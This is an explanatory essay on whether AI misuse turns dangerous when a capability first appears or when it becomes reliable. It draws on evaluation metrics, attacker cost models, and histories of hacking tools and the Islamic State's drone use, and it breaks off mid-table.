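# Does AI misuse become dangerous when a capability first appears or when it becomes reliable?

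## What it means for misuse to wait on reliability

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for example to break into computer networks, defraud people or help make a weapon. Companies and government institutes test AI systems for these abilities and usually report a success rate, the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A system may succeed at a dangerous task once in a hundred attempts long before it succeeds nine times in ten. People disagree about which of those two moments brings harm in the world, and anyone who decides when a system needs stronger safeguards has to take a position.

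Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "capability" for several different things. Peak capability is the hardest thing a system has done at least once, under the best conditions anyone tried. Reliability is how consistently it succeeds across repeated attempts and changed conditions. Ease of use is how little skill, money, time and equipment a person needs to get the result. Uplift is how much better, faster or more often people do a task with AI than with the tools they already had. A system can easily have some of these without the others. For example, it can work reliably for a specialist with custom software but be useless to everyone else, or be reliable and easy to use but give no uplift because a search engine did the job as well.

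Uplift also depends on who is using the system. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a harmful outcome as a gate and an actor's money, expertise, materials and access as a ladder, with AI adding some of the missing rungs. The same system may get a well-equipped organisation over the gate but leave a novice, someone without training or experience in the task, far below it.

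A single percentage can't fully describe reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) drew on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide it into consistency (the same outcome on repeated runs), robustness (steady performance when conditions change), predictability (knowing when the agent is likely to fail) and safety (a limit on how bad a failure gets). Their score for consistent outcomes rates an agent that always fails a task as highly as one that always succeeds, and is lowest when the agent succeeds half the time. That makes sense for quality engineering, but for misuse what matters is how dependably the agent succeeds, since an attacker has no use for one that always fails.

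### Three rival answers

One answer is that harm follows as soon as a system first shows a capability, because a skilled actor needs only one success. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced systems, accounts for rare successes in its testing software. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that ends a test early once more runs would add little. The tool requires extra data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%, because a single rare success "can be the whole point of the test". This argument concerns measurement and shows only that testers should not miss a rare success.

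Harms that copy themselves are a better case for the view that misuse becomes dangerous when a capability first appears. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, models how AI might help people produce programs that spread from machine to machine and damage data. It identifies one high-grade component as the main bottleneck. Someone who has that component hardly needs a second success, because the program then spreads by itself. But GovAI counts the actor's willingness and the resulting damage as separate parts of the risk, so a first success alone is not a disaster.

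According to the reliability answer, misuse becomes dangerous only when attempts succeed often, cheaply and easily. The argument is mostly about how many people could cause harm, and who they are. *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, an essay on security specialist Bruce Schneier's site, Schneier on Security, separates skill from ability. Any doctor knows how to poison someone, yet murderous doctors are rare, which the essay attributes to the moral code people acquire during the long training that teaches them dangerous skills. AI gives people the ability without the training. If that is right, an expert's first success with an AI system may change little, since experts could often do the harm already and mostly chose not to. The larger change would come when people without that training could do it too.

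*AI's Reliability Gap*, an essay by the pseudonymous arachnemag, reaches a similar conclusion from the economy. It argues that analysts focus on AI's best performance and neglect its typical performance, which determines whether AI systems can harm people at scale. It cites a series of tests on customer service, tax, software and other office work. These are good evidence about office work, where somebody has to answer for each wrong result. But a thief who gets nothing from forty attempts and money from the forty-first has no comparable problem, and the essay doesn't explain why its findings about office work should also apply to crime.

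On one view, how reliable a capability must be before its misuse becomes dangerous depends on what a failed attempt would mean for the attacker, in lost money, time or materials or the risk of arrest. *When Success Rates Mislead*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI systems on security tasks, describes two kinds of attacker. The first tries many systems, loses little when an attempt fails and needs only an occasional success. The second, often working for a state, targets a single live system, where a failed attempt can alert the defenders, cause legal or political trouble, or permanently end the attacker's chance of getting in. A 1% success rate may be enough for the first attacker but useless to the second. On this view, neither first appearance nor reliability marks the point at which misuse becomes dangerous in every case.

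### Repeated attempts and chained steps

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) uses a harmless example, an AI agent that rebooks a flight correctly 70% of the time. An agent is a program that works through a task in steps and uses tools. In three attempts, the chance that all three fail is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, so the chance of at least one success is 97.3%. The chance that all three succeed is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%. How reliable the agent seems therefore depends on whether the user needs one success or needs every attempt to succeed.

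Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. For one task with success rate p and independent attempts, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k equals p^k. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests customer-service agents, introduced pass^k alongside the older pass@k, linking pass@k to the discovery of solutions and pass^k to reliability and consistency. In effect, pass@k is the measure that matters to attackers under the first-appearance answer, while under the reliability answer it is something closer to pass^k.

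A tester sees only the number of successes in a set of runs, not the true success rate p. Yao and colleagues therefore estimate pass^3 as the fraction of possible groups of three runs that contain only successes. With seven successes in ten runs, that is 35 of 120 groups, or 29%, a little under the 34.3% from cubing 0.7.

An average success rate over many tasks doesn't show how reliable a system is on each one. An average of 70% might mean that every task succeeds 70% of the time, or that seven tasks in ten always succeed and three never do. In the second case retrying doesn't help, so pass@3 (at least one success in three tries) and pass^3 (success in all three) are both 70%. Real results lie in between. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 twenty times on each of 507 simulated business tasks. Its average success rate was 66.5%, and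 it succeeded in all twenty runs on 47.5% of the tasks (its pass^20). If every task had had the same 66.5% chance of success, pass^20 would have been about 0.03%. So a low average on a set of dangerous tasks may hide a few that the system already does almost every time.

Most harmful projects take more than one step, and the chance of failure compounds across steps. Suppose a traveller needs ten bookings in a row and one wrong booking ruins the trip. At 90% reliability per booking, the whole trip works out 35% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). At 99%, it works out 90% of the time. A difference that looks small on a chart of scores therefore determines whether the job usually fails or usually succeeds. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI agents can do, mentions a scale that makes this difference clearer, the number of nines of reliability. On this scale, 90%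 has one nine, 99% has two, and each further nine cuts the errors tenfold.

Each added nine of reliability per step also lets a system finish longer tasks. If steps are independent and mistakes go uncorrected, the number of steps at which success falls to one half is the logarithm of 0.5 divided by the logarithm of the success rate per step. That is between six and seven steps at 90%, about 69 at 99% and about 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) concludes that small gains in accuracy per step, which look like a slowdown, can produce large gains in the length of task a system can finish. People watching for misuse could therefore see long tasks go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding without any dramatic change in short ones.

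If the traveller checks each booking and retries once after a failure, a step fails only when both tries fail. The probability of that is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so a 90% step becomes a 99% step and the ten-step trip's chance of success rises from 35% to 90%. The whole gain comes from a person who notices failures and can retry them, with no improvement in the system. The retries add roughly one extra booking per trip.

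This result assumes that steps are independent, failures are visible and retries carry no penalty. Researchers have argued most over independence. A second try may fail for the same reason as the first, so the step's success rate stays at 90% however often the traveller repeats it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats multiplying the step rates only as a baseline, because recovery and dependence between steps can push real success well above or below it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent errors a "useful null model" but finds that the evidence points toward clustered errors, where some runs go fine and others go badly off course, with no good way yet to predict which.

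The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a related simplification in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which is that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for every minute the task would take a human. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a given rate, and under constant risk its 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord has since dropped the assumption of constant risk and concluded that the risk falls as a task proceeds. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) disputes that reading. If tasks differ in difficulty, agents fail the hard ones early and the easy ones remain, so the average risk appears to fall even if the risk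 within each task is constant. The ten-step figures are therefore safe as illustrations but poor forecasts of what an agent will do on a particular long job.

Being able to see failures matters just as much. If the traveller spots only half of the wrong bookings, each step succeeds 94.5% of the time and the whole trip 57% of the time, compared with 35% for someone who never checks and 90% for someone who always does. Spotting failures takes skill. Rabanser and colleagues observe that a human who reviews an agent's work serves as a backstop, which is why coding assistants spread widely while still imperfect. An expert attacker can fill that role, but a novice often cannot, and so may need a far more reliable system to get the same result. Only trials can settle how much novices and experts differ.

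### When a low success rate is enough

An attacker deciding whether to try faces a comparison of expected gain with cost. Write s for the chance that an attempt succeeds, G for what success is worth, c for the cost of making an attempt, and L for the extra loss when an attempt fails. The attempt pays on average when

sG > c + (1 − s)L

which is the same as saying that s must exceed (c + L) / (G + L). Take a success worth 1,000 and an attempt that costs 1, in any currency. The success rate at which trying breaks even then depends almost entirely on L.

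| Extra loss from a failed attempt | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.2% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 91% |

The top row, the wide net, covers an attacker who can retry freely and whose attempts are independent. Such an attacker needs on average 1/s attempts for each success, where s is the success rate, so the expected cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by s. Irregular proposes that testers report this figure beside the success rate. In its own tests, a leading model succeeded on one security challenge in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 a run, or $224 per success. On another it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 a run, or $965 per success. A reader who saw only the percentages would probably conclude that the model could not do these tasks. Irregular concludes that a task should be treated as practically solved when the cost is this manageable,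 and that seems right for an attacker with a few thousand dollars and nothing to fear from failure.

The average number of attempts makes an attack look slightly easier than it is. At a 1% success rate, the first success takes a hundred attempts on average, but a hundred attempts have only a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and reaching 95% takes 299. An attacker who doesn't know the true rate may well give up before then. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) also counts the cost of checking results. It adds the cost of running the system to the cost of checking for each attempt, then divides the total by the chance that an attempt passes the check, which gives the average cost of an accepted result. If a person has to do the checking, their time can easily cost more than the computing.

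The same 1% success rate is much less useful further down the table, where a failure can end the series of attempts as well as cost money. Suppose each failure has a one-in-ten chance of permanently closing the attacker's way in. An attacker who succeeds on 1% of attempts will then eventually get in about 9% of the time, however large the budget. With a 50% success rate, the figure is 91%. Money can't buy more attempts once the way in is closed, so an attacker facing this kind of target is limited by reliability.

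When failures are hidden, a person who retries until a result looks right will stop at the first one that does, even if it is wrong. Suppose a check passes every correct result and 5% of the wrong ones. If a system is right 70% of the time, 98% of the results that pass are correct. If it is right 1% of the time, only 17% are, and running it a thousand more times doesn't change that share. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) shows the effect in a harmless setting. Given enough attempts at a set of mathematics problems, models produced a correct answer to more than 95% of them, but the common methods of picking out the correct answer stopped improving after about a hundred attempts.

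Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested how mistakes limit the value of repeated attempts. They generated 200 solutions to each of a set of programming exercises, selected the first that passed a basic set of tests, and then used stricter tests to check whether it worked. A correct solution earned one point, and the penalty for a wrong one that had passed the basic tests ranged from zero to eight points. Even when computing was treated as free, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer. For a weak model and a high penalty it could be zero, meaning that the user did better by not using the model. Weaker models also produced more wrong solutions that passed the basic tests. The models are old now, but the reasoning still applies, and so does an exception that Stroebl and colleagues allow. A program that checks mathematical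 proofs never accepts a wrong one, so in that case a rare success is as useful as a frequent one to anyone who can pay for the attempts.

Many computer intrusions are like the proof checker in that the intruder can see whether the attempt worked. In other kinds of work, an early mistake may not show until the end, when the time and materials have been used up.

The model is limited because it assumes an attacker who knows the odds and cares only about averages. Costs also vary from person to person. Irregular notes that an expert who builds good tools may pay less per attempt than a testing laboratory does, while an amateur who cannot reproduce the laboratory's set-up may pay more, and that a success costing $500 one year might cost $50 the next. Tests without live defenders will understate how often attacks fail and how much attackers lose when they do. A system that needs less skill lowers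 c for more people, so an attack can become worthwhile for a novice even if the success rate stays the same.

### What each answer predicts

Dividing harm into parts helps test the three answers against cases. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) multiplies the number of actors, the attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm per success. In one example, ten actors each make 200 attacks, with a 6.4% chance of success and $0.8 million of harm per success, or about $102 million a year. The inputs are estimates, but the example describes a serious criminal business in which more than nine in ten attacks fail.

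If misuse becomes dangerous when a capability first appears, harm should rise soon after somebody first demonstrates the capability, while most attempts still fail. Skilled or well-funded actors should cause the early cases, and later gains in reliability should add comparatively little harm. A long delay before harm rises would count against this view, but only if people with the motive had access to the system during that time, since otherwise the delay could just mean that nobody was trying.

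If misuse waits on reliability, harm should stay low through the first demonstrations of a capability and rise when the tool becomes dependable and simple to use. The rise should come mainly from more actors and more attacks, and many of the new attackers should be people who could not have carried out such attacks before. Serious harm from a tool that still failed most of the time would be hard to reconcile with this view, and so would a dependable, easy tool that hardly anyone misused.

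The cost-of-failure answer predicts that misuse should come early, at low success rates, where attempts take little money or effort and failures are obvious. It should come late where each attempt uses up materials, exposes the attacker or fails without any sign. The same order should hold within a single field, with a tool used against many weak targets before it is used against one guarded target. This answer is the easiest of the three to rescue after the fact, because almost any outcome can be explained by deciding afterwards that failure must have mattered a little or a lot to the attacker. A fair test has to establish the consequences of failure from facts known before the harm occurred.

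Each answer may also be right about a different kind of harm. A single success could be enough to cause a rare catastrophe. The harm from fraud and extortion depends on how many attacks succeed, and that number may stay low until ordinary criminals have tools they can use. If a capability becomes reliable within a few months of first appearing, the timing of harm will not show which answer is right. Who the attackers were and how often they failed will be better evidence.

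## Ready-made hacking tools before AI

Computer break-ins are a useful older case because programmers spent decades turning expert skill into products that other people could use. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider do something the program's maker never intended. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is the maker's repair. If misuse becomes dangerous when a capability becomes reliable, attacks on a flaw should multiply once somebody packages a working exploit for it.

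### From public scanners to rented ransomware

In April 1995 the security researchers Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that looked for known weaknesses in the computers on a network. Specialists could already do this with their own scripts, but SATAN let any administrator or intruder who could install a Unix program do it too. Incident reports to the CERT Coordination Center, a US body that helped victims of attacks, rose only slightly, from about 2,300 in 1994 to 2,400 in 1995 and 2,600 in 1996, although commentators had predicted a wave of break-ins. Reports then climbed to nearly 22,000 in 2000. The centre stopped publishing the figure in 2004 because automated attacks had become too common for the count to be informative. Scanners may have contributed to the rise, but the number of computers online was also growing very fast in those years, and an intruder who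 found a weakness still had to exploit it.

In 2003, the programmer H. D. Moore released Metasploit, a free collection of working exploits that all run in a similar way. Security staff use it to test networks. Before then, someone who wanted to use a published flaw usually had to write an exploit or repair the fragments that researchers posted online. Afterwards, a person with some training could pick one that others had already tested. The collection is selective. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) counts 94 entries added in 2022, when people published 1,591 exploits on the code-sharing site GitHub. No count of attacks before and after 2003 isolates Metasploit's effect, so the evidence has to come from comparing flaws that have a ready-made exploit with flaws that don't.

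By 2006 criminals were selling exploit kits on Russian-language forums. A kit bundled several exploits with a control panel. Sellers later rented kits out and kept them up to date. A criminal who couldn't write an exploit now needed only money and a supply of victims. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) used data from a Russian market and found that a tool's price and buyers' interest in it were both correlated with exploitation at scale. The trade also depended on a few suppliers. After Russian police arrested the author of Blackhole, then the leading kit, in October 2013, criminals soon moved to rival kits.

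Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. At first a gang generally had to write the software, break in and collect the money itself. From about 2015, developers began to offer ransomware as a service. They supply the software and the payment system, and "affiliates" carry out the attacks for a share of the ransom. In May 2021 affiliates of one such service attacked Colonial Pipeline. The company shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States for several days and paid about $4.4 million. By 2023 victims were paying ransomware groups more than $1 billion a year.

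We can't credit that whole increase to packaging, because cryptocurrency had also made ransoms much easier to collect and gangs had learned to pick companies that could pay millions. Many affiliates were also competent intruders. The service spared them from writing software and handling payments, but they still needed skill or a stolen password to break into a large company. This history fits the view that misuse becomes dangerous when a capability becomes reliable, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. It also doesn't explain why so many attacks that were technically possible never became common.

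### Why possible attacks stay rare

Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research took up that puzzle in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). About two billion people used the internet, and most ignored most security advice. Yet the estimated share whose accounts were hijacked each year was below 5%. If people were only as safe as their weakest habit, nearly everyone would have been a victim.

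Florêncio and Herley argue that the weakest-link picture assumes an attacker who studies one person and finds that person's worst mistake. Two billion people can't each have such an attacker. Someone who attacks for money uses one method on a large crowd and can't tell beforehand who will fall for it. The full version of the argument, in *Economics of Information Security and Privacy III* (2013), extends the comparison of expected gain with cost to a whole population. An attack on N people pays only if

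(1 − d) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + p_N G_N) > C

Here d is the chance that a bank or other provider stops the fraud, p is each person's chance of falling for the attack, G is what the attacker gains from that person, and C is the cost of attacking everybody.

Their best-known example concerns people who use their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose 1% of customers do this, a program can find the dog's name for 1% of them, and it can find the bank username for 1% of those. The attack then works on one customer in a million, and if that customer's account holds $100, it brings in $100 for every million people tried. The method is obvious, so perhaps a hundred attackers find the same account, which leaves an average of $1 each. An attacker would have to research a million people for less than $1 to make a profit. The customer with the bad password escapes because too few others have the same habit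 to make the attack profitable.

A method can also go unused because an easier one exists. Researchers had demonstrated an attack on the PIN system that protects many European payment cards. By Florêncio and Herley's account, a successful attack would have been worth money, but criminals didn't need it because European shops also accepted American cards that lacked the protection.

The percentages in the dog example are invented, and the argument explains an absence of attacks without testing rival explanations. It also excludes attackers who target a particular person or don't care about money. Within those limits, it gives a clear reason why ready-made tools matter, since they can lower C or help an attacker find the profitable victims.

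### Attackers who avoid new work

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, apply similar economics to the choice of exploits. They assume that criminals who attack in bulk dislike effort and will keep using an exploit as long as it is profitable. Security standards, by contrast, often assume that attackers will sooner or later use every flaw they can.

In their model, an exploit initially works against a share θ of N machines. Owners install patches at a rate λ, so after time t the attacker can still reach Nθe^(−λt) machines. Keeping an old exploit in use costs little, while a new one requires a large upfront payment. The attacker therefore waits to switch until the shrinking pool of machines no longer brings in enough. The switch comes later if the new exploit is expensive, and sooner if each machine is worth more or if the new exploit reaches many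 machines that the old one could not. A second exploit for the same version of the same program reaches mostly the same machines, so attackers should rarely want one.

The data came from Symantec, a large security company, and covered more than a million computers for up to three years each. Allodi and colleagues looked at pairs of attacks on similar machines and checked whether the later attack used the same flaw as the earlier one. The later attack was more likely to use the same flaw than a different one until the gap between the two reached about 800 days. Among pairs 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. The model had predicted that a new exploit would take at least 100 to 400 days to become the better choice.

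They then ran regressions on about 2.3 million records of such pairs. With all controls, each extra year between the two attacks was associated with about 9% fewer machines attacked. The number was about 37% lower if the second flaw was easy to exploit. In the model, this is because an exploit that takes less effort to develop needs fewer victims to be worthwhile. Both results are in the predicted direction, but the regression accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the number of machines attacked.

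In the main exception to the prediction, attackers used two different flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer. The public exploit code for the two flaws was nearly identical, so the second exploit took almost no extra work to make. The results for server software were mixed.

The long delays could have other explanations. Perhaps only a few people can write good exploits and they are short of time, although Allodi and colleagues think competition in underground markets makes this unlikely. Perhaps criminals struggle to find suppliers for the other parts of an attack. The data also come from a single company's customers and can't be used to identify individual attackers. Still, an earlier version of the work, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), found that the arrival of new exploits depended on how often the software was updated, and not on time or knowledge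 of the flaw. This fits poorly with the view that danger begins when a capability first appears, because one more working exploit changes little for bulk attackers while their old one still earns money.

### Published exploit code and later attacks

Attackers never exploit most software flaws. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) counts 1,484 entries in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities at the end of 2025, out of more than 200,000 published flaws, or less than 0.75%. Studies that use wider detection data find higher but still small shares. If publishing a working exploit makes an attack more likely, the increase should be easy to see because the base rate is so low.

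Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, checked whether sensors recorded an attack within a year for flaws disclosed between June 2016 and June 2018. They distinguished proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates that a flaw is exploitable, from exploits built into Metasploit or one of two similar frameworks.

| Group of flaws | Number | Attacked within a year |
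|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 25,159 | 3.7% |
| Proof-of-concept code published | 2,212 | 16.5% |
| Exploit included in a framework | 283 | 37.1% |

Attacks are more common against flaws with public proof-of-concept code, and more common still against those with a tested, easy-to-run exploit, as we would expect if misuse becomes dangerous when a capability becomes reliable. Part of this association remains after adjusting for the vendor, the kind of flaw and the number of published references. The adjusted estimates imply that the odds of attack are about 4.5 times higher where proof-of-concept code is public and 7.4 times higher where a framework includes an exploit.

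These are correlations, though, and selection could explain a good part of them. People write exploits for flaws that are in popular software and give an intruder a lot of control, and criminals would want those flaws anyway. A developer may also add an exploit to a framework because attacks have already begun. Detection could exaggerate the difference too, since the sensors detect known patterns and probably catch attacks built on public code more easily than those built on private code. And only about 105 of the 921 flaws that attackers used were among the 283 with a framework exploit.

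*My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013) tried to reduce the selection problem by sampling flaws with characteristics similar to those of flaws known to be under attack. It found that a flaw's presence in a public database of proof-of-concept exploits was an unreliable guide to real attacks, while flaws in black-market exploit kits did tend to be exploited. This fits the idea that a maintained product matters more than a demonstration, but kit sellers also choose their flaws, presumably favoring those their customers can profit from.

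Timing is a better test of whether publishing exploit code increases exploitation. The first volume of *Prioritization to Prediction*, a series by the Cyentia Institute, a security research firm, reports that detected exploitation rises fivefold when exploit code comes out. Comparing the same flaws before and after publication removes their fixed differences, although news of a flaw and its exploit code often arrive together. *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, published in 2021, found that exploitation ran an average of 98 days earlier when exploit code appeared before the patch than when it appeared after. Among exploited flaws, those with public code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, spread across six times as many organisations.

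Cyentia also tested two innocent explanations for the 98 days. If early code helped defenders, they should have patched sooner, but they took 63 days on average, compared with 53 when the patch came first. If early code merely helped them notice attacks already under way, detection rules should have arrived sooner and caught a burst of activity on their first day. The rules arrived later, and less than 0.2% of all detected activity fell on the first day. These tests leave other explanations open, although Cyentia concludes that it has eliminated every alternative. Code may come out before a patch because a vendor is slow or because attackers already have the flaw, and either could bring attacks forward. The 98-day figure also grows with the length of the study, and the previous volume found 47 days. Kenna Security, which sells vulnerability management software, commissioned the research and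 supplied much of the data.

Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra studied what happens when a flaw is announced publicly before its maker has had time to respond. Their chapter in *Economics of Information Security and Privacy III* covers 1,201 flaws and 960 clients of a US security company during 2006 and 2007. After immediate disclosure, attacks spread about 12 days earlier and the risk of a first attack on any given day was about 50% higher, but the total volume of attacks was about 3.6% lower. They suggest that disclosure makes defenders hurry as well as attackers. In a later paper, *The Effects of Information Disclosure Policy on the Diffusion of Security Attacks* (2012), they again found faster spread and a higher risk of first attack.

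None of these studies chose at random which exploits were published, so they can't fully rule out that exploits tend to be published for flaws attackers would have targeted anyway. Publishing an exploit very probably makes attacks happen sooner, since the timing studies agree on the direction. Nobody knows how many flaws would have escaped attack altogether without a published exploit.

### State groups with rare flaws

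The economic argument above explicitly excludes well-funded groups that pursue particular targets, and these groups provide the strongest counterexamples. The computer worm Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, used four Windows flaws that Microsoft didn't know about. By outside estimates, it destroyed about a thousand uranium centrifuges in Iran. Researchers and journalists attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it. Stuxnet caused this damage even though no criminal market had packaged those four exploits together.

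Stuxnet therefore shows that a capability can cause serious harm before it is easy for ordinary people to use. It is weaker evidence that an unreliable capability is enough, because a rare exploit can be very dependable for the group that built it, and a state has the money and staff to test an attack before using it. Nobody outside the project knows how often the developers failed first. On the cost-of-failure view, they had good reason to practise, because discovery could have ended the operation.

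Attackers also often exploit flaws as zero-days, meaning before a patch is available. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites work by Charrier and Weiner on 138 flaws that were disclosed in 2023 and exploited in the wild, 97 of them as zero-days. Anyone who waited for a public exploit of those 97 would have missed the start of the attacks. The zero-day attackers included criminals as well as states. Even after someone detects an attack, such a flaw stays unpatched for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34, according to figures Mosk (2026) cites in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*

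Early attacks tend to be small. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* also summarises a study in which Bilge and Dumitras searched records from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. Those attacks lasted an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times. The number of attacks isn't the same as the harm they do, because one quiet intrusion into a ministry may matter more than thousands of infected home computers.

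Both patterns appeared in 2017. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published exploits stolen from the US National Security Agency, including one for a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in March. In May, WannaCry, an attack that the US and UK governments attribute to North Korea, used that exploit to hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. In June, Russian military intelligence used it in the NotPetya attack, which the White House estimated had caused about $10 billion in damage. These were state attacks, but by then the flaw was publicly known and no longer new. The worst known harm came within three months of the exploit's publication, on computers whose owners hadn't installed the patch.

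### What defenders gained

Scanners had seemed to threaten defenders, but defenders came to use them routinely. Cyentia's 2021 study used data from nearly 500 organisations that scanned 13 million machines and found more than 6 billion instances of vulnerabilities, more than any staff could have listed by hand. Metasploit let security teams check whether a flaw was exploitable on their own network and whether a repair had worked. It also made it easier to persuade managers who doubted the danger that patching was necessary.

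Published exploits also help defenders decide what to fix first. A common policy is to patch every flaw above a certain severity score. Jacobs and colleagues calculated that patching everything rated 7 or higher out of 10 would have meant fixing 2,773 flaws in their test data to catch about 63% of those that attackers went on to exploit. Their own model, which takes into account whether exploit code exists, caught the same share with 1,091 flaws, or 61% fewer. Exploit code can help defenders in this way even if publishing it has no effect on attacks, as long as it helps predict them.

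Organisations still have to install patches once vendors release them. Cyentia found that they fixed half of the flaws in their Google and Microsoft software within about 22 days, but took roughly 900 days to fix half of those in their Linux and SAP software. A public exploit for a Linux or SAP flaw can therefore stay useful to attackers for years after the patch is available.

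## Consumer drones and the Islamic State

Drones offer a different test of whether misuse follows ease of use than packaged exploits, which people can copy with almost no money or effort. Somebody has to buy a drone, transport it, learn to fly it and replace it after a crash. The best-documented case is the Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014 and attacked its enemies there with shop-bought drones in 2016 and 2017.

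### Twenty years of interest

Rassler (2016), in *Remotely Piloted Innovation*, a study for the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy, traces armed groups' interest in drones to 1993, when the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo experimented with a remote-controlled helicopter for an assassination plot. The sect never used it in an operation. By October 2002 a former US intelligence officer had counted 43 cases in which 14 groups had threatened, developed or used remote-controlled delivery systems. In 2008 researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, concluded that drones had no major advantage over simpler weapons against similar targets, and called them a "niche threat".

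The main exception was Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that Iran supports. It flew a drone into Israel in 2004 and sent three armed ones in 2006, all of which Israeli jets shot down. Haugstvedt (2024), in *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets*, found no further armed drone attack by any non-state group until 2014, when Hezbollah carried out another. An eight-year gap after a public demonstration counts against the view that misuse becomes dangerous when a capability first appears, though not decisively, because few other groups had a state to supply them. The Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon* attributes the slow start to technical and logistical limits.

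Hobbyists could buy model aircraft throughout this period, but flying one well took practice. In the early 2010s, ordinary shops began to sell quadcopters, small drones with four rotors that keep themselves level. Buyers typically need no training to fly one, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *The Rising Threat of Non-State Actor Commercial Drone Use*. This greatly increased the number of users. Eurasia Review's *Off The Shelf* lists only three violent groups with military-grade drones, all backed by Iran, but 40 when it includes commercial models.

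Rassler estimates that Hezbollah took about seven years to go from its first known interest in drones to flying one in an operation. The Islamic State took about one year, probably in part because it could buy commercial drones. Each group then took roughly two more years to load a drone with explosives. Two groups are thin evidence, but the comparison suggests that commercial drones helped a group start flying much sooner and did little to shorten the time from flying to attacking.

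### The campaign in Iraq and Syria

In August 2014 the Islamic State released footage of a Syrian air base it had just captured. It had filmed the base with a DJI Phantom, a popular consumer quadcopter. Through 2015 it used drones mainly to watch enemy positions and make propaganda. In September and October 2016 it attempted at least three attacks using commercial drones carrying explosives, and the third killed two Kurdish fighters and seriously injured two French soldiers. Rassler calls these the first confirmed deaths from a terrorist group's armed drone. The Jamestown Foundation's *Reaping the Whirlwind* reports an earlier case, a Hezbollah drone attack in September 2014 that killed an estimated 23 Syrian rebels.

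The number of attacks then rose quickly. At the peak in spring 2017, during the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul, the group carried out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month across Iraq and Syria, according to *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018). The head of US Special Operations Command recalled a 24-hour period early that year when 70 drones were in the air and the Iraqi offensive "nearly came to a screeching halt". In June, a soldier near Raqqa, the group's Syrian stronghold, still described 15 or 16 attacks a day on his position. Observers reported only seven drone sightings in all of September. Not every sighting involves an attack, so attacks probably fell even further.

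Military officials believe that the bombings killed more than a dozen people. Rassler estimates that dozens more were injured, which may be too low, since a surgeon in Mosul estimated in February 2017 that one hospital was receiving at least ten drone casualties every day. The number of attacks is also uncertain. Haugstvedt found 257 Islamic State drone attacks in open sources from 2006 to 2023, but three or four months at the reported peak rate would produce about that many. Even if there were only 257, most attacks killed nobody. They had larger effects on morale and the pace of the Iraqi advance, though nobody has measured either well.

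### Cronin's account of what spreads

Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of international security, offers a general theory of such cases in the book *Power to the People* (2019). Cronin distinguishes closed innovation, in which governments and scientific elites restrict access to a technology, from open innovation, in which the public can buy it, adapt it and find new uses for it. Nuclear weapons and radar came from closed innovation, while dynamite and consumer drones came from open innovation. In a later article, *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (2020), Cronin adds that users of open technologies don't need to understand how they work. Private groups can now do things that once required a trained army, and though their performance is worse, it is "good enough to kill and to have widespread political impact".

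The conclusion of *Power to the People* lists the traits of technologies that violent groups adopt. The table combines the list in the American Physical Society's review of the book with the list in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, which adds low cost.

| Cronin's trait | The Islamic State's drones |
|---|---|
| Accessible, sold off the shelf | Yes: retailers in many countries sold them |
| Cheap | Yes: the group spent thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment |
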